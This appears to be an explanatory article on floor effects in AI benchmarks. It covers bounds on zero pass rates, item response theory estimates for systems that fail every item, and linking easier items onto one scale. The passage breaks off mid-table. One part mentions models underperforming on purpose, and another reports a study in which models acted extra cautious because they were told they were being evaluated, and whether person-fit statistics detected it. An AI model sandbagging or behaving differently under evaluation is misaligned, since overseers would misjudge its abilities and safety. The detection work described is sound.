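# Floor effects in AI capability tests: measuring systems that score near zero

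## What is a floor effect, and what does a score of zero show?

A floor effect occurs when a test is too hard for many of the people or systems that take it. Their scores bunch at or near the lowest value on the scale, so the scores no longer show differences in ability among them. (Bunching at the top is a ceiling effect.) The standard example is an IQ test written for adults but given to preschool children. Many of the children would get close to the lowest standard score, which is about 40 on most such tests, and a child well ahead of her age could get the same score as a child well behind it. Psychologists therefore write separate tests for young children, with questions easy enough for most of them to score above the floor.

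Floor effects occur in tests of AI systems too. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 200 programming tasks. For each task, the model received a working program and its documentation, but no source code, and had to write new code that behaved the same way. The programs ranged from small command-line tools to the SQLite database and the FFmpeg video software. A task counted as solved only if the rebuilt program passed every test in a hidden set, which typically held several hundred. None of the nine models solved any of the tasks, so Claude Opus 4.7, then a leading model from Anthropic, scored the same as GPT 5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. Counting the tasks on which a model passed at least 95% of the hidden tests did separate a few of them. Opus 4.7 managed this on 3.0% of the tasks, two other Claude models on 2.5% and 1.6%, and the remaining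 six on none. Within a week of the paper's date, Lieret (2026) reported in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that a newer OpenAI model had solved one task.

A single task can also show a floor effect when the test as a whole does not. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of software engineering tasks, seven models averaged 46.2% on the median task. On the hardest task, all seven scored between 2.3% and 2.7%, so that task is almost useless for ranking them, even though none scored exactly zero.

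An item is one question or task in a test. The pass rate is the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds. A language model's output varies from run to run, so its pass rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Ability is the underlying skill the test is meant to measure. Zero is the lowest possible score on the test, but a system that scores zero may still have some of the ability. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares measuring AI to measuring temperature. Celsius degrees are equal steps, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because 0°C is not an absence of heat. The post argues that a zero on a benchmark likewise seldom means complete incapability.

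A test's floor depends on how much a system can score by guessing. ProgramBench has a zero floor because Yang and colleagues removed every hidden test that a dummy program could pass. A multiple-choice test with four options has a chance floor of 25%. Some tests fall in between. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports results on 85 questions about images, many of which involve counting. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, answered 9 correctly with the images and 2 without them. Claude Fable 5 answered 3 correctly with the images, which is hard to tell from blind guessing at GPT-5.5's rate.

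### What zero successes leave open

If a system fails a task in all 20 attempts, the natural estimate of its pass rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. A system with a true pass rate of 10% would fail all 20 attempts with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%.

To find how high the pass rate could be, call it p. If the attempts are independent, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

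(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a system fails all 20 attempts, the 95% upper bound on its true pass rate is 13.9%. Any higher pass rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. For 300 attempts with no successes, the bound is just under 1%. For n attempts, the bound p satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

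| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the pass rate | Shortcut 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is usually credited to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Doctors use it to judge how likely a complication could be when none has happened yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. The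 paper recommends the rule for more than 30 cases, and the table shows why, since the rule is badly off at five attempts.

Five attempts is a realistic number. The image test above has 17 kinds of task with five questions each, and GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17. If the five questions of one kind are independent draws, a zero on that kind is compatible with a pass rate of up to 45%.

AI researchers usually base error bars on the standard error, which for a score s on n questions is √(s(1 − s)/n). This is zero when s is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) then shrink to zero width, which wrongly suggests certainty. It recommends either the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely. For 0 of 20, both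 give a two-sided 95% interval that reaches up to about 16%. This is slightly higher than the one-sided bound of 13.9% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper end.

The best guess is also lower than the upper bound. With the same even starting assumption, the average of the pass rates that remain plausible after 0 of 20 is 1/22, or 4.5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (*The American Statistician*, 2002) warns that using the 95% bound in later calculations, in order to be conservative, can lead to worse decisions, and that different "neutral" starting assumptions can give conflicting advice. It recommends including whatever else is known about the event. That seems right, but the estimate then depends less on the zeros and more on the other knowledge, which may be limited for a new AI system.

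### Why twenty attempts are not twenty tasks

The bound of 13.9% applies to whatever the tester sampled, so twenty attempts at one task limit the system's pass rate on that task only.

Suppose a system always solves half of the tasks in a large pool and never solves the other half, so its average pass rate is 50%. A tester who picks one task at random and runs it 20 times has a 50% chance of seeing 0 of 20, and would be far wrong to treat that score as a bound on the system's general skill. If the tester instead picks 20 different tasks at random and runs each once, the chance of seeing 0 of 20 is about one in a million.

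Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool and splits the uncertainty of a score into two parts. One part comes from which questions happened to get into the test, the other from the randomness of the answers to each question. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n.

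Raising K shrinks only the second term. Once that term is small, more attempts at the same questions help very little, and the tester needs new questions.

Related questions cause a milder form of the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was about three times as large when he accounted for the grouping. His correction doesn't help with a score of zero, because it is also calculated from the spread of the scores, and there is no spread when every score is zero. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model of the grouping gave intervals of the right width across the sample sizes they tried.

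Repeated attempts are also not always independent. If the tester turns off the randomness in a model's output, 20 attempts at one task amount to little more than one attempt.

### How a chance floor hides a little knowledge

Guessing makes small abilities much harder to detect. A system that knows the answers to 4% of the questions on a four-option test and guesses at random on the rest will score 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.25 = 28% on average, compared with 25% for a system that guesses on every question. On a 100-question test, the standard deviation of the pure guesser's score is about 4.3 percentage points, which is more than the 3-point gap between the two systems.

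How long must the test be? Let the tester accept a 5% risk of crediting a pure guesser with knowledge, and ask for an 80% chance of detecting the system that has some. The points on the normal curve that leave 5% and 20% in the tail are 1.645 and 0.842, and the standard formula gives

n = [(1.645 × √(0.25 × 0.75) + 0.842 × √(0.28 × 0.72)) / 0.03]² ≈ 1,320 questions.

If the test has no answer options, the system has to write the answer, and a guess earns nothing. On 100 of these open questions, the system that knows 4% has a 98% chance (1 − 0.96^100) of getting at least one right. The guesser gets none right, so one correct answer is enough to tell the two apart. An 80% chance of detection takes only 40 open questions, compared with 1,320 multiple-choice questions.

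The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of open questions. It assumes that the system can produce every answer it can pick out of a list, and people, at least, often recognise what they cannot recall. If the system could produce only half of those answers, 100 open questions would still reveal its knowledge 87% of the time. The comparison also assumes that blind guesses earn nothing, which is less likely to hold. In the image test they earned about 2%, and at that rate a single correct answer is not proof of knowledge.

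### Four causes of a score at the floor

These bounds apply to the system as tested with a particular harness, which is the software, tools and prompts used to give a model the test. If the harness is broken, 300 failures tightly bound the pass rate with that harness, but not with a working one. A score at the floor can arise in four ways, and the score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

1. The ability is absent. The pass rate is zero, or so small that no practical number of attempts would turn up a success. Failures can make this more plausible by lowering the bound, but they never bring the bound to zero.

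2. The items are too hard to show it. The system has some of the ability and every item demands more, as with the preschool children. GPT-3's zero on the longer tasks of METR, an organisation that measures AI systems, is open to this reading. A strict scoring rule can have the same effect as a hard question. In *KWBench* (2026), a test of whether models notice the real problem in a piece of office work without a hint, a model that misses the problem gets zero for the whole task. On a typical task most leading models did get zero. On the tasks where they cleared that hurdle, twelve models averaged between 72% and 84%. Noticing the problem is what the test is for, so the rule is defensible, but the zeros carry no information about how well a model would have done the rest of the work.

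3. The harness or the answer format fails. A model may lack a tool that the task requires, or give a correct answer in a form that the scoring program rejects, or meet an answer key that is itself wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes expert audits of six physics benchmarks, which found flaws in the materials or the grading of every one. The flaws made the models look substantially weaker than they were. Testers can guard against part of this. Yang and colleagues discarded every hidden test that the original program failed, so a perfect copy would have passed. For the image test, three people answered the same questions and averaged 96.1%, which shows that the questions have findable answers but leaves the software between the model and the image unchecked.

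4. The system declines to try. It may refuse a request that it classes as dangerous, give up early, or do worse than it could on purpose, and for a safety decision the difference between "cannot" and "did not" can matter more than the score. Giving up early is hard to identify even with full records. In ProgramBench, where a model could take up to 1,000 steps on a task, GPT 5.4 made 16 calls on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 475. It is tempting to conclude that GPT 5.4 stopped too soon. But Opus 4.7 came closer to solving the tasks than Sonnet 4.6 did, with only 93 calls, so the number of calls does not settle whether GPT 5.4 would have gained by going on.

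## What does item response theory do with a system that fails every question?

The bounds so far apply to a pass rate, which depends on the tasks as much as on the system. The same model might pass 90% of the easy tasks in a field and 1% of the hard ones. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams to separate the ability of the test-taker from the difficulty of the items. Each test-taker gets an ability score and each item a difficulty score, on the same scale. AI researchers now use IRT to rank models, shorten benchmarks and compare models that answered different questions. But IRT works badly for a system near the floor, and the standard method gives no ability estimate for a system that fails every item.

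### Three models of a correct answer

The simplest IRT model takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. In the Rasch model, the probability P that a system answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Here θ (theta) is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty and e is a constant, about 2.718. The chance of success depends only on the difference θ − b. If ability equals difficulty, the system succeeds half the time. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e. A system one unit above an item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a system three units below it succeeds 4.7% of the time.

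The scale has no natural zero, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would change none of the probabilities. Researchers usually put zero at the average ability of the systems or the average difficulty of the items, so a negative ability only means one below that average.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each item, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

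P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

A system whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time if the question's discrimination, a, is 2, and 62% of the time if a is 0.5. Low discrimination is often a sign of a bad question. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, found that many of the low-discrimination questions in the benchmarks they studied had wrong answer keys.

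The three-parameter model adds a guessing parameter c, the chance that a system with very low ability still gets the item right. If S is the probability from the two-parameter model, then

P = c + (1 − c) × S.

On a four-option question, c is 0.25 if the weakest systems pick at random. Setting c to zero gives the two-parameter model, and also setting a to 1 gives the Rasch model.

### Two weak systems on a hard test

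Information measures how much an item narrows the estimate of ability. An item is informative if the chance of success changes quickly with ability, relative to the random scatter in the answers:

information = (slope of P)² / (P(1 − P)).

Working out the slope for each model gives these formulas:

| Model | Information from one item |
|---|---|
| Rasch | P(1 − P) |
| Two-parameter | a²P(1 − P) |
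| Three-parameter | a²(1 − c)S²(1 − S) / P |

The information in a test is the sum of the information from each item. In large samples, the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of that sum. Without guessing, an item gives the most information about a system whose ability equals the item's difficulty. That maximum is a²/4, where a is the item's discrimination.

Suppose two systems take a test of 20 Rasch items, all at difficulty 0. System A has ability −3 and solves each item with probability 4.7%, so its expected score is 0.95 out of 20. System B has ability −5 and solves each item with probability 0.67%, so its expected score is 0.13. The chance of scoring zero is 38% for A and 87% for B.

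B's odds of solving an item are about a seventh of A's, but a single run of the test often doesn't show the difference. If each takes the test once, A scores higher 57% of the time, B scores higher 5% of the time, and they tie 38% of the time, mostly at zero.

The standard errors are about 1.05 for A and 2.74 for B. For a system this far below the items, 1 − P is close to 1, so the test information roughly equals the expected score. The standard error is about 1 when the expected score is one item and about 3 when it is a tenth of an item.

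If these were four-option questions with a guessing parameter of 0.25, both systems would score above 5 on average, but their scores would reveal less about ability:

| | A, no guessing | B, no guessing | A, c = 0.25 | B, c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score out of 20 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Information from 20 items | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.003 |
| Standard error | 1.05 | 2.74 | 2.98 | 19.5 |
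| Items needed for a standard error of 0.5 | 89 | 602 | 711 | about 30,600 |

A chance floor is much worse than a zero floor because information falls faster as ability drops. When a system's ability is far below the items' difficulty, information is roughly proportional to S if guessing earns nothing, but to S² if guessing earns something. Each unit of ability the system lacks therefore multiplies the number of items needed by about 2.7 on a test with a zero floor, and by up to about 7.4 on a test with a chance floor.

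Higher discrimination makes a hard item less informative about a system this weak. Raising a from 1 to 2 quadruples the item's peak information, from 0.25 to 1, but lowers its information about A from 0.045 to 0.010, because A's chance of solving it falls from 4.7% to 0.25%. A benchmark designer who keeps only the hard items that best separate strong models therefore makes the benchmark less informative about weak ones.

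### Why failures alone give no estimate

The usual way to estimate ability is maximum likelihood, which picks the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. If a system fails all 20 items, the probability of that record is (1 − P)^20, where P is the chance of answering an item correctly. This probability is 38% at an ability of −3, 87% at −5, 98% at −7 and 99.9% at −10. Lowering the ability always makes the record more probable, so the estimate diverges to minus infinity.

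Under the Rasch model, a system that fails every question has no finite maximum-likelihood ability estimate, whatever the set of items. The estimate is the ability at which the expected score equals the actual score. For a score of zero, the probability of a correct answer would have to be zero on every item, which no finite ability gives. A perfect score causes the same problem at the top of the scale.

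This also affects how to read the standard errors for A and B. B's standard error of 2.74 is better read as a sign of how little the test can show about B than as the spread of estimates from repeated tests, since 87% of those tests would produce no finite estimate.

Guessing extends the problem to scores above zero. On 20 identical items with a guessing parameter of c = 0.25, every finite ability gives an expected score above 5, so maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate for any score from 0 to 5. The probability of scoring in that range is 47% for A and 60% for B.

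### Items that no system solves

Difficulty estimates can also diverge. If every system fails an item, each higher value of b makes those failures more probable, so the estimated difficulty goes to plus infinity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which fitted IRT models to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models, describes this problem. It also notes that in the two-parameter model, an item's estimated discrimination grows without limit if every system above some ability passes the item and every system below it fails. Both problems are more likely when there are few test-takers.

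Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed every item on which all the models had the same result. This and the removal of unanswered items cut the collection from 5,255 items to 5,067. Dropping these items is reasonable when comparing those models, because an item that they all fail doesn't distinguish between them. But on ProgramBench, where no model solved any task at first, the same rule would have removed every item.

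Another option is to keep the unsolved items and hold down their difficulty values with a prior, a starting assumption about which difficulties are plausible. Hofmann and colleagues fitted a two-parameter model with priors to 102 language models. Items that no language model solved all received effectively the same maximum difficulty. The researchers warn that a stronger new model would soon reach these items, and that the fitted IRT model could not separate the harder ones from the easier ones. They recommend refitting regularly with results from newer models.

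More flexible models can give worse difficulty estimates. A four-parameter model also sets an upper limit on the probability of answering each item correctly, so even a very able system may fail it. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that the four-parameter model placed questions that no language model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale. This is probably because a very low upper limit explains the failures as well as a very high difficulty does. The data then can't determine the difficulty, and the estimate stays near its starting value.

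A third option is to estimate difficulty from something other than the test results. METR's variant of IRT bases a task's difficulty on the time skilled people need for it, so a task can have a finite difficulty before any AI system has solved it.

### Getting a finite answer for the system

A Bayesian estimate of ability combines the test record with a prior. The prior is usually a normal distribution, and the estimate is often the posterior mode, the ability that is most plausible once the record is taken together with the prior. For a system that fails n Rasch items at difficulty 0, under a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the posterior mode satisfies

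−θ = n × s² × P(θ).

This has a finite solution because the prior makes very low abilities implausible. With 20 failures, the mode is about −2.1 if s = 1 and about −3.2 if s = 2. The 20 failures are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

The estimate depends on the number of failed items, n, and the prior's standard deviation, s, only through the product n × s², so doubling s moves the estimate as far as quadrupling n. With s = 1, a tester would need 80 straight failures to reach the estimate that s = 2 gives after 20.

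A prior with s = 1 also nearly rules B out before the test starts, because it puts the chance of an ability below −5 at about 1 in 3.5 million. The usual approximation then gives B's estimate of −2.1 a standard error of 0.59. This makes the estimate look more precise than the one for A, which has a standard error of 1.05 from the test alone, but B's true ability is almost five times 0.59 away from the estimate.

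A prior is reasonable if the new system resembles the systems that set the scale, because the spread of their abilities is then evidence about its ability. That resemblance is harder to argue for a system much weaker than the rest, which is the kind that tends to score zero. A tester who uses a prior should at least also report the estimate under a wider one.

Warm's *Weighted likelihood estimation of ability in item response theory* (1989) offers a way to get a finite estimate without choosing a prior. The method weights the likelihood to remove the main part of the bias in maximum likelihood. Partchev notes in *Bias-corrected (Warm's) estimates of ability*, the manual page for a function in the R statistics software, that the estimates stay finite even when every answer is wrong.

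For the Rasch and two-parameter models, the weight is the square root of the test's information. On 20 identical items, this is equivalent to adding half a success and half a failure. A score of zero becomes 0.5 out of 21, or 2.4%, which corresponds to an ability of −3.7.

The estimate of −3.7 follows entirely from the length and difficulty of the test. A system that fails 20 items at difficulty 3 would get an estimate of −0.7, and one that fails 40 items at difficulty 0 would get −4.4. No system that takes the original test can get an estimate below −3.7, however weak it is. Over many repetitions of the test, the estimates would average −2.8 for A, close to its true ability of −3, and −3.6 for B, far from its true ability of −5.

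Warm's thesis of the same title proves that the method is less biased than maximum likelihood, with the same variance in large samples. In its simulations, the method also beat maximum likelihood and Bayesian modal estimates on several criteria. These results are a good reason to use the method for systems that solve a few items, but a much weaker reason to trust it for B, because a test of 20 items is far from a large sample. Linacre, in *Warm's Mean Weighted Likelihood Estimates (WLE) of Rasch Measures*, notes that Warm's estimates generally differ from maximum likelihood by less than the standard error. That comparison can't be made for a record of all failures, which has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate.

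The last remedy is to report an upper bound instead of an estimate. In the Rasch model, the 13.9% bound on the pass rate after 20 failures at difficulty 0 corresponds to an ability of −1.8, so the tester can report that the system's ability is probably below −1.8. With 300 failures, the bound would be −4.6. On four-option questions, a score of 5 out of 20, the average score from guessing, gives a bound of only about −1.0.

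The table compares the methods for a score of zero and a score of one:

| Method | 0 of 20 correct | 1 of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | no finite value | −2.9 |
| Warm's method | −3.7 | −2.6 |
| Posterior mode, prior standard deviation 1 | −2.1 | −1.8 |
| Posterior mode, prior standard deviation 2 | −3.2 | −2.4 |
| 95% upper bound | −1.8 | −1.3 |

With the narrower prior, a system that solves nothing gets a higher estimate (−2.1) than maximum likelihood gives to a system that solves one item (−2.9). Ability estimates from two studies are therefore comparable near the floor only if both treated zero scores the same way.

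The upper bound is the safest result to report for a single all-failures record. It needs no prior and is correct for both A and B, but it relies on the item difficulties being right and can't rank the two systems. If both score zero on the same items, the other methods can't rank them either, because the two records are identical.

### A record too uniform to check

IRT can also help testers spot a record that doesn't reflect the system's real ability. A person-fit statistic compares a system's pattern of answers with the pattern expected at its estimated ability. The fit is poor when a system fails easy items and passes hard ones, which in human exams can be a sign of cheating or carelessness.

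Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by instructing models to behave with maximum caution because they were being evaluated. The test was HarmBench, which checks whether models refuse harmful requests, so extra caution made the models look safer than they normally were. Some models received the instruction for every item, and others only for some items. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, person-fit caught at least 80% of the runs where the instruction covered only some items, under every wording of the instruction. It caught only 35% of the runs where the instruction covered every item.

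A record of nothing but failures is an extreme case of a uniform pattern. It contains no successes on hard questions alongside failures on easy ones, so it looks like the record of a very weak system, and person-fit statistics can't flag it. A broken harness or a system that declined to try could produce the same record. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues detected 84% of the uniform changes by comparing each model's new ability estimate with an older one, but this method requires an earlier estimate from a test on which the model was not already at the floor.

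### Fitting the models to few systems

The item difficulties were known in the example, but in practice researchers have to estimate them from the same results as the abilities. AI data are poorly suited to this. Exams for people often have thousands of test-takers, while AI benchmarks usually have far fewer models and far more items. The models' abilities may also form clusters or a lopsided distribution instead of a bell curve.

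Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied how much this matters. They took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used language model benchmarks and simulated answers under three common IRT models. Because they generated the data themselves, they knew the true values and could check the estimates against them. Across 18,000 simulation conditions, they compared four estimation tools from recent benchmark studies:

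- Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of abilities, usually a normal one, and then finds the item properties that best explain the answers.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws many samples of abilities and item properties from the posterior distribution.
- Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution that a computer can fit quickly. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) found it orders of magnitude faster than MCMC, with the same accuracy.
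- The neural pseudo-Siamese estimator uses a neural network to estimate abilities and item properties together. Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, introduced it.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether each tool could run on large benchmarks and how reliable its model rankings, predicted scores and item properties were. The classical estimators could become infeasible at that scale. The scalable ones could run, but their rankings and item properties could be unreliable when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed. The paper gives the sample sizes and diagnostics needed for such an analysis.

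This matters for floor effects because abilities are clustered when many models score near zero and a few score well. A tester might switch to a faster tool because the benchmark has thousands of items, then get unreliable rankings because so few models have taken the benchmark.

More encouragingly, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* refitted its IRT model to random subsets of its language models and found that even a quarter of them gave a difficulty ranking of the questions that correlated with the full ranking at 0.998 or higher. But random subsets of one collection have roughly the same mix of weak and strong models, so this doesn't show what would happen with a different mix. Ability estimates also depend on the distances between the questions' difficulties, which are harder to recover than their order.

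Discrimination is harder to estimate than the order of difficulty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted the two-parameter model to each. On AdvBench, another test of refusing harmful requests, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept on average only 28% of it in the other. On HarmBench, the figure was 38%. With priors on the item properties, these figures rose to 68% and 76%. Even with 192 models, the data alone were not enough for a stable fit.

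Researchers can also easily publish these estimates without reporting their uncertainty. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) criticises the neural pseudo-Siamese estimator for giving only a single value for each ability and difficulty, and adds a method for calculating the uncertainty after training. Without an uncertainty estimate, the ability value for a system at the floor looks as precise as the value for a system in the middle of the scale.

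### Priors and guessing in recent AI studies

Both of the large studies described here use the two-parameter model and a prior on ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report the posterior mode under a standard normal prior, the s = 1 case in the example, so the estimate for a model that failed every item would depend heavily on that choice of prior. Hofmann and colleagues fitted their model with hierarchical priors, so the data help set the centre and width of the prior. They also used the posterior mode to estimate the ability of new models. Hierarchical priors avoid a fixed guess at the spread of abilities, but that spread still comes from the models in the collection, and a much weaker system may not belong with those models.

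Neither study's statistical model accounts for guessing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested adding a guessing parameter, using AIC and BIC, two measures of how well a model fits the data that include a penalty for extra parameters. The guessing parameter improved AIC on only one of the eight benchmarks and BIC on none. This is a sound reason to leave guessing out of their analysis, because the language models wrote free responses and had no options to guess from, but it doesn't justify leaving guessing out for multiple-choice tests.

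Hofmann and colleagues applied the two-parameter model, which has no guessing parameter, to multiple-choice tests. These included MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, and HellaSwag, where the model picks one of four endings to a short text. Leaving out guessing on such tests can distort the ability estimate. Suppose a system guesses on 20 four-option questions, all with Rasch difficulties of 0, and gets 5 right. Without a guessing parameter, its estimated ability is −1.1, with a standard error of about 0.5. If the guessing parameter c is set to 0.25, the same score gives no finite estimate. In a real study the fitted difficulties would shift too, which could reduce the error or move it into other estimates.

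This matters most for the earliest stages of training, which Hofmann and colleagues set out to measure. In one demonstration on HellaSwag, they kept asking questions until the standard error was small enough, which took about 20 questions at the start of training and more than 80 midway through. The early standard errors were probably too small because the formula had no guessing term. Even so, with ten questions per benchmark, the method's scores predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark with an average error of about 10 places, compared with 20 for plain accuracy on random questions. But those averages cover all of training, so they don't show how well the method works for a model still near chance.

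A simple alternative is to fix c at the chance level instead of estimating it. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* lists this option, a Rasch model with a fixed guessing floor, among IRT models. Only systems near the floor provide much evidence about c, and most collections have few of them, so a fixed value is often more stable than an estimated one. Fixing c still assumes that weak systems score at chance, but a weak system may favour one answer position and score above or below it.

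## How can easier questions be added so that all scores stay on one scale?

No statistical method can rank two systems that failed all the same questions. To separate them, a tester has to ask questions that they sometimes get right.

In the earlier example, system A had an ability of −3, system B had an ability of −5, and all 20 items had a difficulty of 0. If the tester adds 20 Rasch items at difficulty −4, A's ability is one unit above the difficulty of the new items, so A solves each with probability 73.1% and gets 14.6 of them right on average. B's ability is one unit below, so B solves each with probability 26.9% and averages 5.4.

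| | A, hard items only | A, all 40 items | B, hard items only | B, all 40 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number correct | 0.95 | 15.6 | 0.13 | 5.5 |
| Information | 0.90 | 4.84 | 0.13 | 4.07 |
| Standard error | 1.05 | 0.45 | 2.74 | 0.50 |
| Chance of failing every item | 38% | almost 0 | 87% | 0.2% |

A now outscores B more than 99% of the time, compared with 57% on the hard items alone. B also gets a finite maximum-likelihood estimate in nearly every run.

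Most of this gain comes from the new items being easier, and little comes from having more items. If the tester had instead added 20 more items at difficulty 0, the standard errors would be 0.74 for A and 1.94 for B. For B, the 20 easy items provide as much information as about 590 hard ones. The gain is larger on a test with a chance floor. On four-option questions with a guessing parameter of 0.25, the easy items cut A's standard error from 2.98 to 0.60 and B's from 19.5 to 0.75.

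The easier items lower the floor but don't remove it. A third system with an ability of −9 is as far below the new items as B is below the old ones, and it would fail all 20 new items 87% of the time.

### What the smaller standard errors take for granted

The calculation assumes that the tester knows the distance between the two sets of items, which is 4 units here. Suppose the easy items are really at −4, but the tester believes they are at −3. With average scores, A's estimate is then −2.24 instead of −3, and B's is −4.05 instead of −5. The two systems keep their order and most of the gap between them, but both look closer than they are to strong systems that took only the hard items. The standard errors would be 0.41 and 0.49, so the tester could not detect the mistake from the output.

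The calculation also assumes that the easy and hard items measure the same ability. This assumption matters most for the weakest systems, because the easy items supply most of the information about them (81% for A and 97% for B). If the hard items require a system to design a program and the easy ones require only correct syntax, B's estimate is almost entirely a measure of syntax.

For language models, the evidence that one ability is enough is mixed. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, and used them to predict a new model's scores on 112 tasks it had not taken. Their best method used several abilities, one of which counted towards every question. From the new model's answers to 16 questions, it predicted the scores with an average error of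 less than 7 percentage points, and it did better than a method that used a single ability. So there is a strong general ability, but it doesn't capture everything that helps predict scores.

Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they put all six of their benchmarks on one scale than when they gave each its own. A single scale can fail completely on safety tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three abilities explained 77% of the variation between models on their eight benchmarks, and that some benchmarks were negatively correlated. One of these, OR-Bench-Hard, rewards models for answering harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse. If OR-Bench-Hard and HarmBench items were on the same scale, a model that became more cautious would gain on the HarmBench items and lose on the OR-Bench-Hard items.

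### Three ways to link two sets of items

The Rasch scale has no natural zero, so separate analyses of two tests put their zeros in different places. Linking the tests means finding the shift that lines up the zeros. The two-parameter model also needs a stretching factor, because the two analyses may use units of different sizes. Psychologists call this procedure equating if the tests are two forms of the same test, and linking if they are different tests. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, a handbook chapter on educational testing, classifies the ways of collecting the data by who takes which items.

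Suppose strong systems take the hard items and weak systems take the easy items, and both groups also take the same five questions, called anchor items. In the analysis of the strong systems, the hard items have an average difficulty of 0 and the anchors average −2. In the analysis of the weak systems, the easy items average 0 and the anchors average +2. Because the anchors are the same questions in both, the tester subtracts 4 from every value in the second analysis, which moves the anchors to −2 and the easy items to −4.

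*PISA-based test for schools* used this design to connect a test for individual schools to PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds. The researchers added PISA questions to the school test and gave it to over 95,000 students in four countries. They kept the PISA questions at their known difficulties and estimated the difficulties of the other questions on the same scale.

**Shared test-takers.** The same systems can instead take both sets. In the Rasch model, the logarithm of a system's odds of success on an item equals θ − b, its ability minus the item's difficulty. Subtracting the value for a hard item from the value for an easy one gives

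(θ − b_easy) − (θ − b_hard) = b_hard − b_easy.

Subtracting a system's log-odds on the hard items from its log-odds on the easy items cancels out its ability, so any system that takes both sets gives an estimate of how much they differ in difficulty. For A, the log-odds of a correct answer are 1 on the easy items and −3 on the hard ones, a difference of 4. For B, they are −1 and −5, which also differ by 4.

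Some systems give much better estimates of the distance than others. With 20 items in each set, the standard error is about 1.2 from A alone and about 2.8 from B alone, though the figure for B is a rough approximation because B seldom solves a hard item. A single system does best at an ability of −2, halfway between the two sets, where the standard error is about 1.0. Ten systems at −2 would reduce this to about 0.3.

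When people take two tests, the order can matter, so researchers often have half the group take them in the opposite order. They can also split a large population at random, give each half a different test, and treat any difference in average scores as a difference between the tests. Random splitting is harder with AI models because there are few of them, and the models that took an old easy benchmark are usually much weaker than those that took a new hard one.

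Testers can also place questions on the scale using a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the systems' answers, such as the time skilled people need for each task, which METR uses. This works even if the original and easier tests share no questions and no system has taken both. But the estimated gap in difficulty between the two tests is then only as accurate as the assumed relation between that measure and difficulty for AI systems.

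### When no system connects the two sets

Having every system take both the easy and the hard items is not always enough to put all scores on one scale. Suppose five strong systems pass all 20 easy items and half of the hard ones, while five weak systems pass half of the easy items and none of the hard ones. If the hard items have difficulty 0 and the easy ones −d, the strong systems have abilities of about 0, because they pass half of the hard items, and the weak ones have abilities of about −d.

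A strong system passes an easy item with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), and a weak system fails a hard item with the same probability. There are 200 such answers in the data, 100 easy passes and 100 hard failures. The probability of getting all of them is

[1/(1 + e^−d)]^200.

| Distance d | Probability of all 200 answers |
|---|---|
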